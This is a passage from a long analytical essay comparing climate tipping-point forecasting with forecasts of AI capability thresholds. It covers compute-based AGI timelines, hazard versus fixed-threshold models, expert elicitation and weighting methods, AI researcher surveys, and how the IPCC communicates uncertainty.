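Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained successive image-recognition systems until each matched the performance of AlexNet, a system from 2012. By 2019, the best method needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra thought that progress on a transformative model would be slower, because researchers could not yet optimise directly for a model that did not exist, as they can for a simple test. Her estimate of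 30% a year implies a halving every 32 months, while the 200% a year that Epoch AI later measured implies one in under eight months.

Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other and expected readers to change it.

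The error has a large effect because it compounds. The largest training run of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra's central requirement was about 3 × 10³⁴, roughly 11.5 orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI's data, as Alexander reports them, show training compute growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute would reach the requirement in 17 years if algorithms improved by 30% a year, and in 11 years if they improved by 200%. If training compute only doubled each year, it would take 28 and 15 years respectively. A forecast therefore depends more on algorithmic progress when spending and hardware grow more slowly.

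Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified a reason: Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute required but single values for the rates at which hardware prices fall and algorithms improve. In the integral, her probability distribution therefore had almost no width along the driver's axis. If she had given algorithmic progress a range from 30% to 200% a year, much more of the probability would have fallen on early dates. Iseri and colleagues avoided this problem by carrying the uncertainty in climate sensitivity through to the result.

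Correcting the trajectory does not show that the rest of the forecast is right. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that the hard part is estimating how much compute AGI requires. It points out that Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced the anchors with his own estimate. Crox's recalculated date of 2030 follows from the new growth rates only if the compute requirement is about right, which will remain untested until someone crosses the threshold.

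### Learning from a threshold not yet crossed

Suppose an AI forecast treats the base-10 logarithm of the threshold as normally distributed, with a mean of 30 (10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute) and a standard deviation of 2.5. The forecast also assumes that the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP and that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

Today's level is 3 factors of ten below the mean, or 1.2 standard deviations. The distribution therefore gives an 11.5% chance that the threshold lies below what developers have already used. If nobody has achieved the capability, the forecaster can remove that part of the distribution and scale up the rest. Next year the driver will be at 10²⁸, which has a cumulative probability of 21.2%. The probability of crossing within the year is then:

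(21.2% − 11.5%) / (100% − 11.5%) = 10.9%

At half the growth, the driver reaches only 10²⁷·⁵ and the probability of a crossing is 4.9%. With the original growth, the probability rises with each year that passes without a crossing, to 16.8% in the second year, 23.7% in the third and 31.1% in the fourth. It rises because the driver is moving into the densest part of the distribution, and because ruling out lower thresholds makes the remaining ones more likely.

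A climate scientist usually cannot remove that 11.5%, because a tipping may be under way unnoticed. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models this possibility by making the catastrophe visible only after a random delay. Standard economic models of unknown thresholds instead assume that a catastrophe follows as soon as the threshold is crossed, so every level reached without one is safe.

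The "legacy of the past" is the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe. It depends on how long the effects take to appear. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a tipping under way would have become visible by now. Seeing nothing then cuts the probability from 11.5% to 1.3%. If the chance is only 10%, as it might be for an ice sheet, seeing nothing cuts it only to 10.5%. A recent, rapid rise in greenhouse gases leaves a larger legacy than the same rise long ago, because there has been less time for the effect to appear.

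Published estimates of Greenland's threshold range from 0.8 to 3 °C. A log-normal curve fitted roughly to that range, with a median of 1.5 °C, puts about 43% of the probability below today's warming of 1.4 °C and 56% below 1.6 °C. If warming peaks at 1.6 °C, the probability that it will have exceeded the threshold is therefore about 56%. A scientist who took the lack of a visible collapse as proof that the threshold had not yet been crossed would rule out values below 1.4 °C and report about 23%.

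A large legacy can justify less caution. In Liski and Salanié's model, if cutting emissions would do little to reduce the damage from a catastrophe already triggered, a planner who thinks one is probably on its way emits more, because there is less left to protect. If cuts would reduce the damage, the planner cuts emissions sharply at first. The legacy shrinks as years pass without a catastrophe, so the planner can let emissions rise again.

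AI forecasters are more justified in using the 10.9%, but they may also learn of a crossing late. A company may test a model for months before releasing it, and users may take longer to discover what it can do. If there is a 90% chance that a crossing would have become known by now, 1.3% of the probability should remain below today's level. This small correction matters most for forecasts for the next few months.

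### Scenarios and single forecasts

Climate scientists usually give a probability of crossing a threshold for each emissions scenario, rather than one overall probability. They leave open which scenario will happen because that depends on what governments do. In Deutloff and colleagues' study, the average probability of crossing a threshold before 2500 is 37% in a low-emissions scenario called SSP1-2.6, 64% in the scenario closest to current policies, and about 95% in the highest-emissions scenario. A government can use these figures to see how much risk it would avoid by cutting emissions.

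AI forecasters more often produce a single distribution of dates, which already includes their guess about how much companies will invest. This is more useful to people who have to plan around AI but can't influence it. It is less useful to people who can, because it doesn't separate the effect of their own decisions from other factors.

In the hypothetical AI forecast, the probability of crossing the threshold within five years is 76% at the original growth rate and 35% at half that rate. A forecaster who considers the two rates equally likely would report 55%. That may be a good prediction, but it doesn't show that governments or companies could lower the probability by 41 percentage points by halving growth.

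The slower case roughly corresponds to every developer freezing the size of its training runs while algorithms keep improving at the same rate. By Epoch AI's estimates, algorithms contribute almost half of the growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten. The freeze would therefore reduce the probability of crossing the threshold within a year from about 11% to about 5%.

AI forecasts would benefit from using scenarios as climate forecasts do, as long as somebody also estimates how likely each scenario is. Without those estimates, readers choose a scenario themselves and may treat an extreme one as the expected outcome. Labeling one scenario "current policies" partly solves the problem, because readers can then see what happens if nobody changes course. An equivalent scenario for AI could extend the investment plans that companies have already announced.

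### A fixed threshold or a yearly hazard

The calculations so far treat the threshold as a fixed number that nobody knows. Many economists instead give each year a probability of tipping that depends on the temperature, known as a hazard rate. In Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, the probability of getting through a year without tipping is:

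P(no tipping this year) = exp(−λ × degrees of warming above a safe level)

There is no hazard below the safe level, and above it the constant λ sets how quickly the hazard rises with temperature. Cai and colleagues preferred this approach to a fixed threshold partly because temperatures in their model can fall as well as rise. In a fixed-threshold model without delay, an element tips even if the temperature exceeds the threshold for only one year, which they considered unrealistically abrupt.

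The two approaches can agree for a long time and then diverge. Suppose warming rises to 2 °C and stays there. If the threshold is fixed and equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 4 °C, the probability of having crossed it remains at one third, because further crossings would require more warming. With a constant hazard of 0.4% a year for each degree above 1 °C, the probability of tipping is 33% after 100 years at 2 °C, 55% after 200 and 86% after 500, and it continues to rise towards 100% unless the temperature falls.

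The 10.9% calculated for the hypothetical AI forecast comes entirely from not knowing where a fixed threshold lies, although it looks like a hazard. It would drop to zero if the driver stopped at today's level and no crossing had gone unnoticed, whereas a true hazard would remain. Liski and Salanié point out that the hazard approach is also memoryless, so a century of safety at 2 °C provides no reassurance about the next year at 2 °C.

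The climate probably has both kinds of uncertainty. An ice sheet's threshold depends on its shape and surroundings and is close to a fixed number. The chance that natural fluctuations tip the Atlantic circulation when it is near its threshold is a true hazard. A combined model would draw the threshold from a probability distribution and add a hazard that increases as the temperature approaches that threshold.

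In the experiments on abrupt abilities in small models, which models of a given size learned a skill depended partly on chance. The hazard for AI may therefore apply per training run instead of per year. If each run at a given scale has a 5% chance of producing a capability and developers complete ten such runs a year, there is a 40% chance that at least one produces it that year. Freezing the size of training runs would then leave a risk that depends on the number of runs. For broad capabilities that draw on many skills, good luck in one skill may offset bad luck in another, so the fixed threshold may be the better approximation.

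### When the driver falls again

Global temperature can fall after a peak if people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026) write in *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* that even if warming eventually returns to 1.5 °C, it will now almost inevitably exceed that level first. Ice sheets may survive a short overshoot because they respond slowly, but corals have little such protection. According to the review, warming could realistically return to 1.5 °C by 2100 only if it peaks no higher than about 1.8 °C.

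Nobody knows exactly how long each element can remain beyond its threshold without tipping. The time an element takes to collapse is only a rough guide, because the safe duration depends on how quickly the intact system responds to a disturbance. Deutloff and colleagues therefore calculated upper and lower limits for the probability of tipping. They calculated the upper limit by assuming that an element tips as soon as the temperature crosses its threshold, and the lower limit by assuming that it tips only if the average temperature between 2400 and 2500 is above the threshold. In the scenario close to current policies, the limits are 64% and 62%, since the temperature keeps rising in most runs. In SSP1-1.9, the scenario with the most pronounced overshoot, the upper limit is more than twice the lower one.

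Möller and colleagues estimate that, for peaks below 2 °C, each additional 0.1 °C of overshoot adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points to the probability that at least one of their four tipping elements tips by 2300. For peaks above 2.5 °C, each additional 0.1 °C adds more than 3 percentage points. The Amazon contributes most to this acceleration because its threshold range begins at 2 °C. Returning quickly to lower temperatures greatly reduces the risk. In scenarios that peak near 1.7 °C and return below 1.5 °C by 2100, the probability stays at or below 10%.

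Bringing temperatures back down matters even more for the ice sheets, and returning to 1.5 °C may not be enough. Even if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C without overshoot, Möller and colleagues find that at least one of the four elements eventually tips in more than half of cases. They suggest that warming would need to fall below 1 °C to keep the long-term risk small.

Effective compute has no comparable way down. A shortage of chips or a government limit could shrink training runs, but researchers would still have the algorithms they had discovered. Suppose a limit cut the largest permitted run to a tenth of its size. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute would return to its previous level in about two years. To keep it down, governments would have to keep tightening the limit or slow down research.

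AI capabilities also lack the delay that protects ice sheets. A successful training run produces a working model within weeks or months, and the model keeps its abilities even if the next run is smaller. In this respect, an AI capability resembles a coral reef more than an ice sheet. AI forecasters should therefore use the highest level of effective compute reached so far, which corresponds to the upper of Deutloff and colleagues' two limits.

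### Feedback on the driver

Carbon from thawing permafrost and a dying Amazon could push other elements over their thresholds. To measure this effect, Deutloff and colleagues ran every simulation a second time, with the forest and the permafrost starting to emit carbon once the temperature crossed their thresholds. The model added these emissions to human emissions each year.

The effect on other thresholds was small. In the scenario close to current policies, the average probability of triggering a tipping element rose by 3 percentage points from 64%, the largest increase in any of the five scenarios. The median extra warming in that scenario never exceeded 0.22 °C, though in the worst 5% of runs the extra warming reached at least 0.91 °C by 2500. Extra warming matters only if it pushes the temperature past a threshold it would otherwise have just missed. Each extra tonne of carbon also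 warms the planet less at higher concentrations, so the feedback's effect declines in the high-emissions scenarios.

The 3 points do not cover every feedback. The study leaves out the physical links between elements and the gradual thaw of permafrost, which has no threshold but could release a further 260 billion tonnes of carbon. However, its estimates of carbon from the Amazon and permafrost are high compared with some other research.

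Feedback plays a much larger part in Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI speeds up its own development. According to Alexander, adding this loop to Cotra's forecast moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. In February 2026, he thought the loop had barely begun to have an effect. If so, it cannot explain why AI had already progressed faster than Cotra expected.

How much the loop matters depends on how far AI speeds up research. In the hypothetical forecast, suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. Effective compute then grows by about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year instead of one. The probability of crossing the threshold rises from 10.9% to 18% within a year, and from 76% to 96% within five years. Even this moderate speedup adds far more than the 3 points from the carbon feedback. The calculation also leaves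 out compounding, in which faster progress produces a further speedup.

The carbon feedback weakens relative to human emissions as emissions grow, and the Amazon and the permafrost can each release only a limited amount of carbon. The AI feedback has no such known limit on the timescale of these forecasts, though it may weaken as research gets harder. Leaving out the AI feedback may make a forecast wrong by a decade, whereas the error from leaving out the carbon feedback is small.

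The AI feedback also links the trajectory to the threshold. If capabilities need little compute, AI will start helping with research sooner, and the driver will accelerate toward a threshold that is already close. Low thresholds and fast trajectories therefore tend to occur together. Multiplying separate distributions for the threshold and the trajectory misses this link and understates the chance of an early crossing. Deutloff and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the thresholds first and then letting each simulated trajectory respond as it crosses them. An AI forecaster can do the same with the compute needed to automate each part of AI research.

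## Asking experts for threshold probabilities

A forecaster can ask a group of experts how likely the world is to cross the threshold, instead of inferring a threshold distribution from published studies. The best-known climate survey of this kind asked for probabilities at stated amounts of warming, whereas AI surveys usually ask for a year. Answers given as years are harder to interpret and update.

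### How Kriegler and colleagues questioned climate scientists

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) surveyed 52 climate scientists by computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006 for *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. The 2008 list of tipping elements drew on the same scientists' rankings. Participants chose the elements they felt able to comment on and rated their own expertise on each. Between 10 and 16 gave probabilities for each of the five main candidates: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon, the Atlantic circulation and El Niño.

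The researchers defined each event by its final state. The West Antarctic ice sheet had to break up and leave an archipelago. At least half of the present Amazon forest had to turn into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland, assuming people cleared no more than 20% of it. Some of these changes take many centuries, so the experts gave the probability of triggering each change, that is, of starting it or making it inevitable.

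Each scientist answered for three ranges of warming by 2200: less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and more than 4 °C. Kriegler and colleagues measured warming from 2000, so their figures are about 0.6 °C lower than those measured from the preindustrial level. The scientists did not have to predict emissions or climate sensitivity, because the warming was given in the question.

The separation was incomplete because each range covers many possible temperature paths, and what happens to an ice sheet also depends on temperatures after 2200, which the scientists had to imagine for themselves. Part of the disagreement about Greenland may therefore come from different assumptions about those later temperatures.

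### Probability intervals and devices against overconfidence

Nine of the 52 scientists declined to give any probabilities. Those who declined to assess a particular element gave reasons such as conflicting model results or the event being too far in the future. The other 43 gave a lower and an upper probability for the events they chose to assess, and Kriegler and colleagues interpreted these as betting prices. Suppose a scientist would pay at most 20 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the Amazon tips, and would not sell that bet for less than 70 cents. The scientist's interval is then 20% to 70%. Someone who knows nothing would refuse to bet at any price, which gives an interval of 0 to 100%.

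People tend to give intervals that are too narrow, so the questionnaire led participants to the numbers in steps. They first said whether they thought triggering or not triggering was more probable. They then ruled out the verbal descriptions of probability, such as "very likely", that did not fit their belief. Finally, they gave the two bounds, and the software checked all the answers for consistency.

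Lam and Majszak describe two further techniques. Participants had to imagine a colleague judging their work 20 years later, which encouraged them to widen their intervals. The researchers also phrased the questions in the negative, to make participants less likely to anchor on what they already believed. Lam and Majszak note that imagining the colleague also encourages cautious answers and may lead experts to underestimate a real danger.

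Once everyone had answered, the researchers sent all the participants the compiled, anonymous results and let them revise their answers. Nobody pressed them to agree. In the final answers, a third of the intervals covered at least half of the range from 0 to 100%.

The intervals also helped with a problem in every survey of rare events. Asking people about a catastrophe can make it seem more plausible and lead them to give it some probability. A participant limited to one number would have to choose between zero and a figure that might overstate the risk. In this survey, participants could express concern through the upper bound and doubt through a lower bound of zero. They gave a lower bound of zero in 71% of cases for the lowest warming range, 33% for the middle range and 10% for the highest.

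### Combining the answers

For each element, Kriegler and colleagues separately averaged the lower and upper bounds given by "core" experts, broadly those who rated their expertise on that element highest. They had no good way to decide whose answers deserved more weight, and they doubted that equal weights were neutral. They therefore also let the weights vary by up to 50%, then up to 100%, and recorded the lowest and highest averages.

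Suppose four experts give lower bounds of 0, 0, 20% and 60%. With equal weights, the average is 20%. If each weight can be up to 50% higher or lower, the lowest possible average is 10%. If each weight can be anything from zero to double, all the weight can go to the two experts who answered zero, so the lowest possible average is zero. At this widest setting, the lowest average uses only the answers of the less worried half of the panel.

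The chance of triggering at least one of the five changes depends on how the events are related. If two events each have a probability of 30%, the chance of at least one is 30% if they always happen together, 51% if they are independent and 60% if they never happen together. The researchers therefore also asked participants how learning that one element had tipped would change their probability for another. For 12 of the 20 pairs, most of those who answered saw an effect, and for seven of those 12, most expected the first event to make the second more likely.

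| Warming by 2200, relative to 2000 | Lower bound for at least one event, equal weights | Lower bound, weights from zero to double |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

Kriegler and colleagues put the cautious figures of 16% and 56% in the paper's summary. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research publicly reported the 16% figure as a one-in-six chance that at least one element would tip, but it was a lower bound. The upper bounds were almost useless because they were all 100%, except for 86% for the lowest warming range with equal weights.

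The figures are also old. One of the five events concerns El Niño, which Armstrong McKay and colleagues no longer count as a tipping element. The scientists also answered before much of the recent evidence from West Antarctica was available. Lam and Majszak argue that expert judgements need regular updating, but as of 2022 nobody had repeated the survey.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

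Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) did have a way to decide whose answers deserved more weight. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, they asked experts how much the ice sheets would add to sea level. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a later analysis of the answers, reproduces one of the questions. For a global temperature rise of 5 °C by 2100, each expert estimated the effect on sea level, in millimetres, of Greenland's snow accumulation, meltwater run-off and ice discharge into the sea, giving a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value for each.

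The experts also answered "seed" questions, whose true answers let the researchers measure how well each expert judged uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a co-author of the paper, had developed this method of weighting experts by their performance decades earlier. If an expert's ranges are accurate, about one true answer in 20 should fall below the 5% value, one above the 95% value and the other 18 in between. The chance that a well-calibrated expert's ranges would contain ten or fewer of 20 answers is less than one in 100,000, so an expert who does that badly gets almost no weight. Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could score well by giving ranges so wide that they almost always contained the answer.

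The experts' weighted estimate was a 5% chance that the ice sheets would raise sea level by more than 7.5 metres by 2200 in the 5 °C scenario. Bamber and colleagues advised planners to consider a total rise of more than two metres this century.

Researchers disagree about how to combine such answers. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal re-examined an earlier elicitation by Bamber and Willy Aspinall and proposed another way to combine the experts' uncertainties. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. If researchers publish the equal-weight result next to the weighted one, readers can judge how much such a dispute matters.

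The test questions and the real questions in the 2019 study both concerned measurable quantities. Nobody can set an equivalent test for the temperature at which the Greenland ice sheet tips, because no scientist has seen it happen. An expert who estimates run-off well probably has useful knowledge about the threshold, but this is an assumption that the test scores don't confirm.

### What surveys ask AI experts

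AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of authors from six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% responded, and the group analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

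For one question, respondents estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

A second question was about when every occupation would be automated, and the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for the first. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, at 69 years. AI Impacts could not fully explain it, although differences in definition and phrasing probably contribute. Climate scientists could not easily misread "largely ice-free" this badly. Until AI surveys define their thresholds as concretely, a change in wording can affect the forecasts more than a decade of AI progress does.

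*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives another reason for caution. In a small set of historical predictions, people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the prediction. The AI Impacts medians have not followed this pattern so far, since the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. But if respondents had used all the available evidence in 2016, later revisions should have been about as likely to make the date later as earlier. All three revisions made it earlier, two of them by several years.

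The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public specific, quantifiable questions and tracks the accuracy of their answers over time, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. In late spring 2026, for example, it asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population.

The institute's expert panel also forecasts everyday uses of AI. According to Portfolio, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The median expert still expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. After 2030, the institute can check which estimate was closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert also thought AI would be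 comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which nobody can check for well over a decade.

A third group, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. The 272 participants went through three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continue, and that five would if governments and companies adopt cost-effective safeguards.

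These conditional questions resemble the emissions scenarios in climate research, and the answers show how much difference the experts expect safeguards to make. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against adding up the 24 probabilities because the categories overlap and the risks may affect one another. Kriegler and colleagues could give a combined figure because they had asked about such interactions.

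### Asking about compute instead of a year

An expert's forecast of the year a capability will arrive combines a belief about how much effective compute the capability requires with a belief about how fast effective compute will grow. Suppose one expert thinks AGI needs a million times today's effective compute and expects tenfold growth every year. A second thinks it needs only a thousand times as much but expects tenfold growth every two years. Both expect AGI in six years, so a survey that asked for a year would record them as agreeing. If effective compute then grows tenfold a year, the second expert should halve the estimate to three years, while the first should leave it unchanged.

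Kriegler's design would separate beliefs about the threshold from beliefs about the compute trajectory. An AI survey could describe training runs with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 times the effective compute of the largest run so far, and ask for the probability that each would produce the capability. The answers would give points on the threshold distribution. A different group, with expertise in chips and investment, could estimate the trajectory, and the forecaster could combine the two as Iseri and colleagues did for Greenland.

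The answers would also stay useful longer. The AI Impacts answers were 21 months old when the group published them. At the growth rate in Alexander's retrospective, effective compute would have risen about 60-fold in that time. A researcher can't tell how respondents would change their 2042 estimate after such a rise. If the same people had given probabilities for 1,000 times the compute of the largest run in 2024, the researcher would only need to check how close developers had come to that level.

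An AI survey would need to specify more than a climate survey does. Respondents may interpret "1,000 times today's effective compute" differently, so the survey could fix the algorithms at a given date, as Cotra did, and vary only the training compute. It would also have to state how much compute a model may use at inference and how often it must succeed.

A survey could also condition its questions on a test result. For example, it could ask computer security experts how much damage a criminal group could do with an AI that solves 80% of a given set of hacking tasks. The experts would not need an opinion about compute or algorithms, and anyone could check whether a new model had reached the stated score. However, a test covers only part of what an attacker has to do, and once models solve nearly all the tasks, the score no longer distinguishes between them. Test scores are therefore a better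 basis than compute for questions about the next year or two, but a worse one for questions about thresholds further away.

Surveys should still ask for a year when someone has to plan around a date, but they should also ask for the compute, so that readers can see why the respondents disagree.

### Intervals, panels and disagreement

Probability intervals should also be easy to use for AI thresholds. An AI expert who thinks a capability might need anything from ten to a billion times today's compute may have no single probability for the middle of that range, and forcing one would suggest knowledge the expert doesn't have. However, the combined interval may be too wide to guide a decision, as happened with Kriegler's upper bounds. A survey can also collect a best estimate and publish it alongside the interval.

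Most reports of AI surveys understate how much the choice of average matters. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was about 18%, but the median was 10%. Kriegler's method uses means, so it would give 18%. Varying each respondent's weight from zero to double would give a range from 10% or less to at least 26%, depending on which half of the respondents received all the weight. That range represents the beliefs of the 1,489 respondents more faithfully than either single figure.

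Asking about a risk directly may also raise the probability people give it, as Kriegler and colleagues feared. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. As Portfolio points out, this does not contradict the AI Impacts result, because someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about other things. AI surveys would be better if they let people give a lower bound of zero, or decline to give a probability and explain why.

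Separate panels are also worth copying, although the work needs to be divided differently for AI capabilities. An ice-sheet specialist can understand both how Greenland melts and how much warming it takes. But few people know both which steps in making a biological weapon are hard and how AI models improve with compute. Biologists could define what an AI system must be able to do to help someone make such a weapon, and AI researchers could then estimate the compute that this requires.

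Kriegler and colleagues published every participant's interval anonymously and listed the participants separately. Readers can see, for example, that one participant thought the melting of Greenland would probably still be avoidable in 2200 however much the world warmed. An average would hide that opinion and a real dispute about the feedbacks.

AI surveys sometimes publish a similar spread. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%. If the panel had also answered questions about compute, readers could tell whether the two groups disagreed about the difficulty of the mathematics or the speed of progress.

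### How far performance weighting would help in AI

AI experts' forecasts can be tested often because developers release new models every few weeks, and each release settles questions about test scores, prices and training compute. An AI expert could build up a record of 50 resolved forecasts within a year, while a climate scientist may wait decades to learn whether a long-range forecast was right.

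The results of these 50 forecasts would be correlated. If a new training method makes all models better at once, everyone who expected fast progress will do well on most of the questions, whether they understood something important or were just lucky once. Organisers would learn more from questions that cover several years and include some where progress could fall short of expectations.

More importantly, skill on these questions may not extend to thresholds. Someone can predict next year's scores well by extending a trend line, without knowing how high the score must be before an AI can replace a company's programmers. Two experts with equally good records could disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much compute an automated coder needs, and their records would give no reason to prefer either estimate. The records would still show which experts give ranges that are too narrow, and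 that habit probably extends to thresholds.

Test questions that resemble the real question would help more. Before publishing an experiment like the one by Zhao and colleagues, researchers could ask experts at what size most models will learn the task. Developers could ask the same about skills that smaller models lack before a large training run. An expert who repeatedly predicts these small thresholds correctly has given some evidence of being able to predict large ones, even though a broad capability combines many skills. Until such records exist, performance-weighted results are worth publishing alongside equal-weighted ones, but they don't justify ignoring experts with low scores.

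### Experts who rely on the same evidence

Lam and Majszak write that expert judgement about tipping points complements the output of climate models but is not independent of it. Experts use their judgement to build and adjust the models, then learn from the results. If a model leaves out a feedback, the experts who rely on it may all underestimate the risk, and their agreement will make the mistake look well supported.

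The effect on a large panel can be severe. Suppose that all experts' errors are equally large on average, and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging *n* experts is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 43 experts provide about as much information as 3.2 independent ones, and 1,580 provide about as much as 3.3. Inviting thousands of AI researchers makes a survey more representative of the field, but it does little to correct a mistake the whole field makes. Many AI forecasters study the same METR time horizons and the same compute estimates from Epoch AI, so a flaw in either could affect nearly all of them.

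One reply is that Kriegler's method did not count agreement as extra evidence. Averaging ten identical intervals gives the same interval, so agreement does not make the combined answer more precise. The participants also disagreed widely, which suggests that they were not simply repeating one model's output.

Lam and Majszak add that theory and evidence from past climates can correct a shared reliance on models. For example, work on rate-induced tipping suggested that the Atlantic circulation could collapse without passing its usual threshold. They say this work made the IPCC less sure that the circulation would survive the century, although none of the latest large models showed an abrupt collapse.

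AI forecasters have fewer such outside checks because they have no past transition to study. They can still ask respondents which evidence they relied on most, then report the results separately for each type of evidence. If everyone who relied on time horizons says 2030 and everyone who relied on economic data says 2045, the survey contains about two independent opinions, however many people took part.

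Letting experts revise their answers after seeing the others makes those answers even less independent. Revision is worth keeping because it corrects misunderstandings of the question, but organisers should also publish the first answers.

### Experts with a commercial stake

Majszak and Jebeile (2023) list the criteria that philosophers suggest for judging experts, which include a good track record and freedom from bias. In AI, these two can conflict. Employees of leading AI companies know about unpublished models and training runs, but they often own shares whose value depends on what people expect of AI.

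It isn't obvious which way a stake would bias company employees. A forecast that AGI is close may attract investors, but it may also bring regulation, so shifting every employee's answer in the same direction wouldn't correct for the bias. Some employees raise the problem themselves. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her.

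AI company employees and outsiders seem to differ. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical that AI research would lead to explosive growth. Financial interest or inside knowledge could explain this, as could a tendency for people who expect rapid progress to join the companies. The sample is too small to show how large the difference is.

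Excluding company employees would remove the conflict of interest but also the best-informed people. The AI Impacts survey already comes close to excluding them unintentionally. Its organisers think company researchers are probably under-represented because it recruits people who publish at conferences and in journals, where the leading companies publish less than they used to. Surveys should instead recruit enough company employees and outside experts, ask them to declare their shareholdings, and report each group's answers separately.

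Performance weighting would not remove the conflict of interest either. An employee who has seen an unreleased model can predict its test scores better than any outsider, and would gain weight in the panel for that reason alone. The employee could also answer the scoring questions honestly but slant the answer about AGI, which nobody will be able to check for years. Organisers can limit insiders' advantage by scoring experts only on questions nobody has inside information about, such as the result of an experiment that an independent laboratory has not yet run.

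## Telling the public and governments about an uncertain threshold

The IPCC describes dangers with uncertain thresholds using two scales, one for how probable an outcome is and another for how good the evidence is. AI companies and forecasters share no such vocabulary, and often announce either a single date or a danger they cannot rule out. Only a few experiments have tested how people react to uncertain thresholds, and the results are less encouraging than many climate communicators had hoped.

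### The IPCC's two scales

On the likelihood scale, each phrase stands for a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the quality of the evidence and how much the studies agree. Lam and Majszak illustrate the two scales with a medium-confidence finding from the IPCC's 2021 report that precipitation over land has "likely" increased since 1950. "Likely" means a probability of 66% or more. "Medium confidence" applies to the whole statement, including that probability.

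Expert judgement also affects the stated likelihood. In the IPCC's 2013 temperature projections, 90% of the model results fell within a range that would normally be called "very likely". The IPCC called it only "likely", because it thought the models did not cover all the uncertainty. It took the same approach in 2021.

### How the wording on the Atlantic circulation changed

In 2013, the IPCC called a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation before 2100 "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%. Its 2019 report on the oceans and ice repeated the phrase, with medium confidence. In 2021, the IPCC dropped the phrase and expressed medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100.

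The IPCC had become less sure that the evidence could support a figure as low as 10%, because the models tend to make the circulation too stable and leave out meltwater from Greenland. Readers could easily take the new sentence to mean that the IPCC now considered a collapse more probable, but the sentence gives no probability, and medium confidence does not mean 50%.

Suppose an author thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the models are sound, in which case a collapse has a 5% probability. If the models are unsound, the author can say only that the probability is between zero and 50%. The overall probability is then between 3% and 20%. "Very unlikely" would be too strong, but "unlikely" would be correct, and a government would learn more from it than from a confidence level alone.

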